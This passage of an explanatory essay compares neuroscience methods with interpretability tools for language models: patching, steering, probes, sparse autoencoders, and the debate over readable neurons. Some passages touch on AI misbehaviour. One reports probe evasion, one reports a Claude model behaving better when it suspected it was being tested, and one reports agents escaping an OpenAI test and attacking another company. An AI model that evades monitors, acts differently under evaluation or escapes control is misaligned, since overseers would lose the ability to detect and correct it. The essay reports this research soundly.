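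Finally, researchers can all study the identical network. Neuroscientists soon lose access to any cell they have recorded, because electrodes come out, animals die and cells change. Olah and his collaborators all knew that the neuron labelled 4c:447 in InceptionV1 was a car detector, and could start from it when studying the neurons connected to it. Language-model researchers have also studied the same models as one another, notably GPT-2, a small one that OpenAI released in 2019. But companies now release new models every few weeks, and a catalogue of one model's neurons doesn't apply directly to the next. Old findings would remain more useful if different networks developed the same parts. Olah told 80,000 Hours that image networks often do, even when their designs and training data differ.

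### Gradients, exact reruns and saved checkpoints

Olah's list does not mention gradients, which may be the most powerful form of access of all. A gradient shows how much a score would change if someone slightly changed one of the numbers inside the network. During training, the score is the *loss* L, a measure of how badly the network predicted the next token, and the program updates each weight w by the rule

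new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient for that weight and η is a small step size. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the loss through the layers and computes the gradient for every weight in a single pass. This takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model forwards, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take about 32 billion runs for Qwen2.5-32B. Researchers can use the same algorithm to find which activations most affected an answer.

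Researchers can also repeat an experiment on an artificial network exactly. The zebra finches that lost the brain area Nif recovered their song within two days, so their brains had changed since the damage. A researcher who disables part of a language model can restore the original by reloading the file. They can then try a thousand different disruptions from the same starting point, or stop a model halfway through an answer and continue it in several ways. Exact repetition takes some care, because small rounding differences can change a word between runs, and repeating the work of a model that browsed the web requires a copy of every page it saw.

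Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that experiments can be rerun only on certain kinds of AI. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A system that kept learning would change after reading a newspaper, as a person does, so an experimenter could no longer be sure that earlier results applied to it.

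Some developers also save copies of a model throughout training, called *checkpoints*. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has done this with models of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the release, which includes the intermediate checkpoints, the training data, the code and the logs. The larger model learned from about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main stage of training. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, which at $2 per chip per hour would cost

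56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

The price covers only the final training run, not the research that led up to it. To have comparable material, a developmental psychologist would need a record of everything a child had ever heard and a working copy of the child's brain from every week of the child's life.

Researchers use checkpoints to study when an ability appears. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses several families of models with saved checkpoints, including five small GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Comparing the five can show which stages of learning are typical and which depend on the starting weights. Researchers who study human twins have far less control, since even identical twins hear different sentences.

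### Probes and ablation

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the difference between true and false statements. They run it on a few thousand of each and save the residual stream at the last token of every statement. They then train the probe, often in the form

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

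The x values are the saved numbers, the probe learns the w values and b, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the probe classifies new statements accurately, the activations contain information that separates true from false.

The neuroscience counterpart of probing is decoding, and Horikawa used much the same kind of linear method to read captions from brain scans. In both fields, a successful decoder shows that information is present but not that the system uses it. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, acknowledges this limit in his own probes, which detect whether a concept is present but not what a model intends. He also cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which a neuron seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different set of text. Probes can also be deliberately evaded. Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of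 cases that one probe caught to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a component by switching it off. This is called *ablation*, and it is the counterpart of lesioning brain tissue or silencing cells with light. The simplest version replaces an activation with zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers it slightly better to use the component's average activation over many inputs, because zero has no special meaning inside a network and may be a value that later layers never normally receive.

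Ablation can mislead because the rest of the network may compensate, much as planning activity recovered in the mice after researchers silenced one side of the brain. When researchers disable certain attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, other heads that usually do little take over part of their function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that added 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3. Reloading the model between experiments does not solve the problem, because the backup heads are in later layers and respond within the same run, without further training.

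Ablation is also imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Removing a component may spoil the answer by disrupting any of these.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* avoids much of this by changing one thing at a time. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

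1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model then answers "Paris", the patched component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The prompts are alike in language and grammar, so neither is likely to explain the result.

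To measure the effect, researchers often use the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The share of the effect that a patch restores is

restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Then

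restored = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

and patching this one component has restored 75% of the effect. That doesn't mean the component does 75% of the work. A component in a late layer may simply be passing on what earlier ones worked out, and patching one of those might restore 75% as well.

The percentage also depends on the score used. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, these logit differences would give "Paris" a probability of 98.2% in the clean run, 11.9% in the corrupted run and 92.4% in the patched run, so the same patch would restore 93% of the effect. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of score can change which components look important, as can the method of corrupting the prompt. An influential study added random noise to the model's representation of the subject and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers.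 Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it nearly disappeared when they swapped one landmark or name for another instead. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and recommend swapping.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the model still gets the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Suppose a model gets an answer right only if components A and B both work. Corrupting either one ruins the answer, so both show up as necessary, but restoring only one in a corrupted run achieves nothing because the other is still wrong. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one has no effect. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus are probably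 closer to this second case, since an animal recovers from losing one of them but not from losing both. An experimenter who tests only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit.

Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country may locate the components that handle the person, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because those play the same role in both sentences. The result may not hold for sentences unlike the ones tested.

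Activation patching copies a network's activations exactly, and neuroscience has no close counterpart to it. The nearest may be the experiment in which Liu and Ramirez reactivated a mouse's memory of a shock. They could choose which cells fired, but they could not reproduce how strongly each one had fired or when.

Testing all of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons this way would take 1.77 million patched runs for one pair of prompts. Gradients offer a shortcut called attribution patching:

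effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

Researchers can estimate the effect of every neuron with two forward runs and one backward pass, then check the most promising ones with real patches. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, and it can be badly wrong where that assumption fails.

Researchers can transplant parts between models. *Weight Patching* (2026) starts with a base model and a specialised version of it. Copying activations from the specialised model into the base model shows where a new skill takes effect during a run, and copying weights helps researchers search for where the skill is stored. The equivalent in people would be to move synapses from a trained pianist's brain into the same person's brain as it was before the first lesson.

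### Steering

The counterpart of stimulating a brain region is *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the residual stream:

new x = x + αv

Here x is the running vector, v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. One way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of text and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Another is to take a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In 2024 Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of its model, "Golden Gate Claude", with one feature's activity turned far up. Its answers kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever people asked.

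Steering has also revealed misbehavior that ordinary testing missed. Henry recounts an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 on its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The company had built 100 scenarios to elicit misbehavior. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% its responses mentioned a suspicion that the scenario was a test. Researchers then looked for directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. They found some simply by contrasting a sentence that introduced a scenario as fictional with one that introduced it as real. When they steered against these directions, the model mentioned tests less often. With some of the directions, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases, although most settings gave between 0 and 5%.

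Steering along random directions had neither effect, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause them. This is a stricter control than the sham stimulation given to the patient who saw Parvizi's face change, because random steering does alter the model's activations, while sham stimulation delivers no current. The experiment does not show why the model behaved better when it suspected a test. Anthropic thinks noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not conclude that the model had been scheming. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of cases.

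### Olah's talk to neuroscientists

In 2026, Olah made his case to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon with 1,366 attendees. He spoke by video link and asked the organisers not to post the talk online. ccli, a neuroscientist in the audience, published an account based on notes.

Olah began with his worries about AI, which included AI weapons, authoritarian governments and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He said "two to three years" were left to influence how AI turns out. He then answered people who dismiss language models as mere predictors of text. As ccli understood the argument, predicting well enough eventually requires something like understanding, much as keeping a machine in the air for longer and longer eventually requires making it fly instead of improving its parachute. Olah answered critics who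 call AI progress engineering rather than science by saying that evolution also produced the human brain through endless tinkering.

Anthropic researchers found patterns of activation in a model for concepts such as happiness, anger and calm, and could turn them up or down to change how the model behaved. The patterns followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current stretch of text, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity.

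Olah asked the audience to help, arguing that language models also have neurons and are easier to study than brains, so researchers who cannot understand language models probably cannot understand the brain either. ccli agreed with most of this. A researcher can freeze and reset a model, control experiments far better than with a mouse, and run many more tests than the most motivated graduate student could. But ccli thought Olah had misjudged the audience. Ten years earlier, neuroscience was a reasonable choice both for people who wanted to understand intelligence in general and for people who wanted to understand brains. Many of the first group have since moved to AI, where there is more money, and those who remain tend to care about animals and brains for their own sake. ccli, who is "probably still more interested in worm intelligence", also found it self-important of AI researchers to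 make decisions for so many other people. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and some people posted memes in the conference chat.

These objections concern what neuroscientists should work on and do not affect Olah's claim about access. His inference about the brain is less secure. If researchers failed to understand a system that they can record completely, that would be a bad sign for brain research, but not a conclusive one. Lillicrap and Kording raised the possibility that a brain is more modular than a language model, which would make it easier to describe.

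### Is a language model a "white box"?

In 2023, Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope drew a stronger conclusion from the same advantages. They argued that AI will be easy to control, partly because neural networks are "white boxes" and brains are black boxes. Nobody can see most of what happens in a child's brain or adjust its synapses, so parents rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. Engineers can read and change everything in a network, and Belrose wrote that they could analyse and manipulate it however they wanted at essentially no cost.

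Byrnes objected to this in an exchange with Belrose, arguing that a software engineer given a terabyte of compiled code, and free to do anything with it, would probably still call it closer to a black box than a white one. The engineer would hold that view despite being able to look at every bit and step through the program as it ran. Olah had also compared a network's weights to a compiled program. Byrnes added that interpretability researchers were spending weeks or months on tiny parts of models that were already two generations old, so analysis was hardly effortless.

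Belrose answered that gradients make a network easier to change than a compiled program. Changing what a compiled program does requires someone to decompile it and work out its logic. Belrose could instead *fine-tune* a network with a trillion weights, meaning train it further on examples of the desired behaviour, using gradients to determine which way to move every weight. If the old behaviour might remain in the fine-tuned model, Belrose could train a new network on that model's output, though this would take a lot of computing power.

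Byrnes replied that being easy to change and being easy to understand are hardly related. A sealed box with many knobs on the outside can be adjusted by someone who doesn't know how it works. A simple mechanical thermostat with a broken dial cannot be adjusted, but anyone can learn how it works in thirty seconds. Pope later said that the white-box argument was about how much better optimisation works with access to a system's insides, and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He said it held even if the person optimising had no idea how the system worked.

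With that clarification, the two sides disagree much less about opacity than the terms "black box" and "white box" suggest. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes suggests dropping both terms and proposes two statements that he thinks everyone should accept. The first is that it might take decades to explain satisfyingly why a language model reliably outputs "apple" and not "banana" after some prompt, whereas an aircraft's designers could probably explain quite quickly why it tilts to the left in thin air. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and apply gradient descent to it, which nobody can do even to a mouse brain.

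Researchers still disagree about how much control gradients provide. Pope and Belrose argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because the parts of the network that supported it could improve the training score instead. Byrnes notes that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, though he suspects this is because brains learn by a cruder method. Pope and Belrose's argument is plausible for a plan that uses much of the network during training, but weaker for a tendency that uses little of it and appears only in situations the training never included, since the gradient depends on the training examples. To find such a tendency, someone would have to understand the model or happen to test the right situation.

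### Who has access?

The methods above all require the weights, which the companies behind the strongest models mostly keep secret. Researchers at those companies can use every tool described here. Outsiders can do little more than a psychologist interviewing a volunteer, although they can ask far more questions.

Developers of open models differ in how much they release. Alibaba published the finished weights of Qwen2.5-32B, which is enough for probes, patching and steering. Studying how a model developed also requires its checkpoints and training data, and Ettinger and colleagues count only a few projects, such as Olmo, that release those. These fully open models are much smaller than the largest open ones. Large models are harder to study because almost any experiment starts with running the model. At one byte per weight, just storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 35 chips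 with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Qwen2.5-32B fits on one such chip.

Investigators can lack access to a model even when there is an urgent reason to look inside it. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. The outside investigators could not query the main model involved, according to Henry and to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

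For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations instead. This resembles neuroscientists' use of digital twins and has the same drawback, since the open model may process the text differently from the closed one.

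## Can the individual neurons of a large model be read?

Anyone with a model's weights can record all its artificial neurons, but the recordings explain little unless somebody can work out what the neurons do. If each neuron had a short, accurate description, researchers could begin to trace how the model reaches an answer, step by step. For several years most of them thought it was hopeless to describe neurons this way and studied other units instead. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped persuade them argued that they had misread the evidence.

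### A neuron for cats and cars

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is *polysemantic*. Language models have them too. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make circuits hard to follow. If ten neurons take part in a computation and each could be responding to any of four things, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

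Olah's group suspected that networks were saving space. In the same study, InceptionV1's car detector seemed to pass its signal to neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons, for later layers to recover. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When most features were absent from most inputs, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

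Suppose two artificial neurons have to store three features, namely whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a ladder. Each feature is a direction on a plane that has one axis per neuron. Only two directions on a plane can be at right angles, but three will fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)  car = (−½, √3/2)  ladder = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores a picture by adding the directions of everything in it. It reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number for that feature, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. A picture of a cat gives 1 for cat and −½ for each of the other two features, which become zero, so the network reads the picture correctly. A picture with a cat and a car gives ½ for each of them and −1 for the third feature, so the network identifies the right features but at half their correct values.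 If all three are present, the directions cancel and the network stores (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture.

These errors are tolerable if they are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in 5% of pictures, only 0.7% of pictures contain two or more. But a researcher who looked at the neurons one at a time would be confused, because the first neuron's activation goes up for cats and down for cars and ladders, while the second's goes up for cars and down for ladders.

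However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are at right angles and each points midway between the axes of the same two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover the features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws a similar distinction.

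Two audits in 2023 suggested that most neurons in language models are hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to write and test descriptions of the neurons in a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had more encouraging results. It looked for more than 100 features using probes that could each draw on only a few neurons. It found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as whether a text is in French, while early layers seemed to spread features over many neurons.

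### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. From 2023 their main tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes a vector x from one place in the model and calculates a strength for each feature in a large dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the pattern that feature i responds to, and bᵢ sets how strong the match must be. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the directions d of the active features:

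x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts e, b, c and d to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which favours describing each vector with few features. Training keeps the directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every f and lengthening every d. In the cat, car and ladder example, a dictionary with one entry for each would keep the penalty low, because most pictures would need one active feature or none. The researchers do not specify the features in advance. They work out afterwards what a feature might mean, by reading the passages in which it is most active or having a language model read them.

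In 2024 Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and extracted millions of features. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also for photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature, the one behind Golden Gate Claude, at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says about the bridge, though the experiment used a strength the model would never reach by itself.

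Autoencoders also discard information that the model uses. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the real activations. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The features can also depend on chance. If they were really parts of the model, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (co-author of the "white box" argument) found that autoencoders with different random starting weights disagreed on most features. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons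 of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

Even so, most researchers thought that single neurons were harder to interpret than dictionary features. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which volunteers made sense of dictionary features from image networks more easily than of neurons.

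### Cammarata's reversal

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, spent months re-examining the examples that he and Olah had made famous. He thinks that a network's neurons are its natural parts, and that he and others mistook several ordinary problems for superposition. He presents his essay as a working hypothesis. It runs to 26,000 words, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

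He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He also re-examined the car signal that seemed to be hidden among dog neurons, and found that nothing in later layers recovers it. As far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of that kind. This undermines the original example, but not the evidence from the tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues, which do represent extra features.

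Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories instead of mixing unrelated things, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons caused such mixing, the smallest versions should have had the most of it. The experiment shows that an image classifier can work without arbitrary mixtures. Language models need a separate test because they deal with far more subjects.

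### Two poles of a gated neuron

Most recent language models use a more complicated artificial neuron than the textbook one, which takes a single weighted sum. A *gated* neuron takes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them, after passing one of them through a curve called SiLU:

g = w_gate·x  u = w_up·x  a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g works like a gate. If g is 4, the activation is about 11.8 when u is 3 and about −11.8 when u is −3. If g is −4 and u is 3, the activation is about −0.2. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a strong negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a strong positive one.

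A neuron like this can have two different functions, and Cammarata counts its positive and negative sides, or *poles*, separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) justify this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. When the gate is open and the activation is large, the positive pole responds roughly to the direction w_up + w_gate and the negative pole to w_up − w_gate. These directions are nearly at right angles, so inputs that strongly activate one pole need not have anything in common with inputs that activate the other.

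In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, so it has

64 × 25,600 × 2 ≈ 3.3 million

poles, and the unexplained ones would number roughly 65,000 to 130,000. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

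The 2023 figure of 1.7% readable neurons and this audit's 90% are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed. The audit also counts poles, which raises its figure. A neuron with one clear function at each pole passes twice, but under the 2023 definition it would be polysemantic if the two functions were unrelated.

Cammarata thinks much of the remaining untidiness comes from what he calls *recursive generalization*. As training continues, a neuron's function extends to neighbouring cases, and then to neighbours of those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. Tools can also make a neuron's functions look unrelated when they aren't. A neuron for the Titanic was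 often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the software missed this because it analysed only the preceding words.

These explanations are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, because with enough ingenuity an analyst can find a link between almost any two subjects. The "iy" example is convincing because researchers can check saved checkpoints to see whether the neuron grew in that order. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single thing and how many weak activations are included. He says he kept a number in the essay only because early readers felt lost without one.

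### Can a description predict a neuron?

A description that sounds right may still fail to predict what a neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights that, like Kimi K3, selects a few experts for each token.

The researchers first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. On every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. It should have risen much more if the model's predictions depended on vast numbers of weak activations.

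Next, Tigges and colleagues traced each neuron's circuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. They then grouped the neuron's strong activations by the circuits they belonged to. Most neurons had only one group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, usually related to Colorado but in rare cases to tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

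They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write plain-language descriptions of them. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. To test whether the descriptions captured how strongly a neuron fires on each token, the researchers ablated the neuron, replaced its strong activations with estimates based on the description, and measured how much the model's predictions improved. The estimates reversed 73% of the damage that this method could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a stricter test because agents working from a mistaken description would be unlikely to find such extreme inputs.

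The 95% is less impressive if one wants to find rare events in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a hundred and the judge is right about 95% of passages of either kind. The probability that the neuron really fires in a passage the judge has picked out is then

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

The descriptions also apply mainly to strong activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the better the description fits it.

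### What a neuron adds

Most audits have classified neurons by the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead looks at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap did the work in an Anthropic programme for outside researchers and published it on 23 November. To translate a neuron's output into words, they used a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words.

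Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model from Meta that is active for a question about password cracking and a question about who wrote a Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, as in the cats and cars example. But the neuron's output makes the word "John" more likely, which is correct for both questions, because the password cracker is a program called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

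They also tested the belief that facts are spread across too many neurons to read. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so facts are distributed. But these neurons generally represented things related to the fact, and a researcher could read them one by one. Shone and Dunlap have since tried using neurons to detect harmful text.

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, showed in November 2025 that neurons could form usable circuits. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers also studied questions that require a model to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, and steering these groups changed the answer.

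Shabalin and Piotrowski's results help explain why autoencoders had seemed so much better than neurons. They studied *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. In 13 published transcoders, roughly half of the features active in late layers closely matched single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. Each transcoder had a million features, but a pair shared only about 22,000, close to the 20,480 poles in the layer they were imitating. About half of the shared features matched neurons, so researchers had apparently been using a lot of computing power to rediscover neurons.

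The same study contains some of the best evidence that reading individual neurons is not enough. Neurons were clearly harder to interpret than learned features at weaker activations. When one model translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in the layer examined and none was dedicated to red, whereas the transcoder had features for red alone. In a search for units that detect particular pairs of words, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right pair in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never was. The researchers are not sure that the model itself uses these extra features, and they did not run a systematic test with human judges.

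### Objections and a test on 23 models

*Media Monitor* gives the responses of three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the general outlook much.

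Hilton's percentage is hard to check because researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model they understand. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, though, because a list of neuron descriptions leaves out how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer. Similarly, a list of every worker's job at a large company would not explain how the company came to launch a particular product. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

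Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether Tigges and colleagues' first result holds for other models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed on each token to stay within that limit. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

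| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions at one per second would take more than three days, and that would cover only a single token. Even perfect descriptions could therefore leave unsolved the problem that Lillicrap and Kording raised about networks that play Go.

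The comparison is somewhat unfair to large models. Their loss is lower, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. Researchers also don't need to account for everything a model is doing at a given moment to explain one behaviour, as Transluce's circuits of about 100 neurons show.

inneratom-ai also recounted the model from the original study. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is always on, out of the pruning. Counting its neurons, they had kept about 18% of those in use rather than 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together would have brought the share needed down to 12%. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that decides which tokens each expert receives. A neuron that receives only legal text will seem to specialise in law. The group has not run this check on Tigges and colleagues' model, where the choice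 of expert depends less on which token it is. Nor has it yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises another doubt. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations, but the descriptions might not hold for random strings of words, deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or patterns that appear in the prompt but not in the training data. The BERT neuron that Henry mentions is a precedent for this worry.

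### Superposition outside the neurons

A model with readable neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise, and partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream. Qwen3-32B illustrates the need for compression, since all 1.6 million of its neurons add their output to a residual stream only 5,120 numbers wide. At most 5,120 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap even if every neuron is readable. Researchers who want to know what the stream contains at a given point may therefore still need autoencoders or similar tools.

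Both approaches may also depend too much on the idea that a feature is a direction whose length shows how strongly the feature is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two vectors that each produced one task but, when added together, produced a third, unrelated one. These results show that later layers can respond quite differently to a direction when it is weak than when it is strong, though he designed the vectors to have these effects, and a model's ordinary features may not behave the same way. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore not fit its weak ones.

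Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on describing a whole network in terms of its parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, mostly towards work that could improve safety within 18 months.

### Concept cells and population codes

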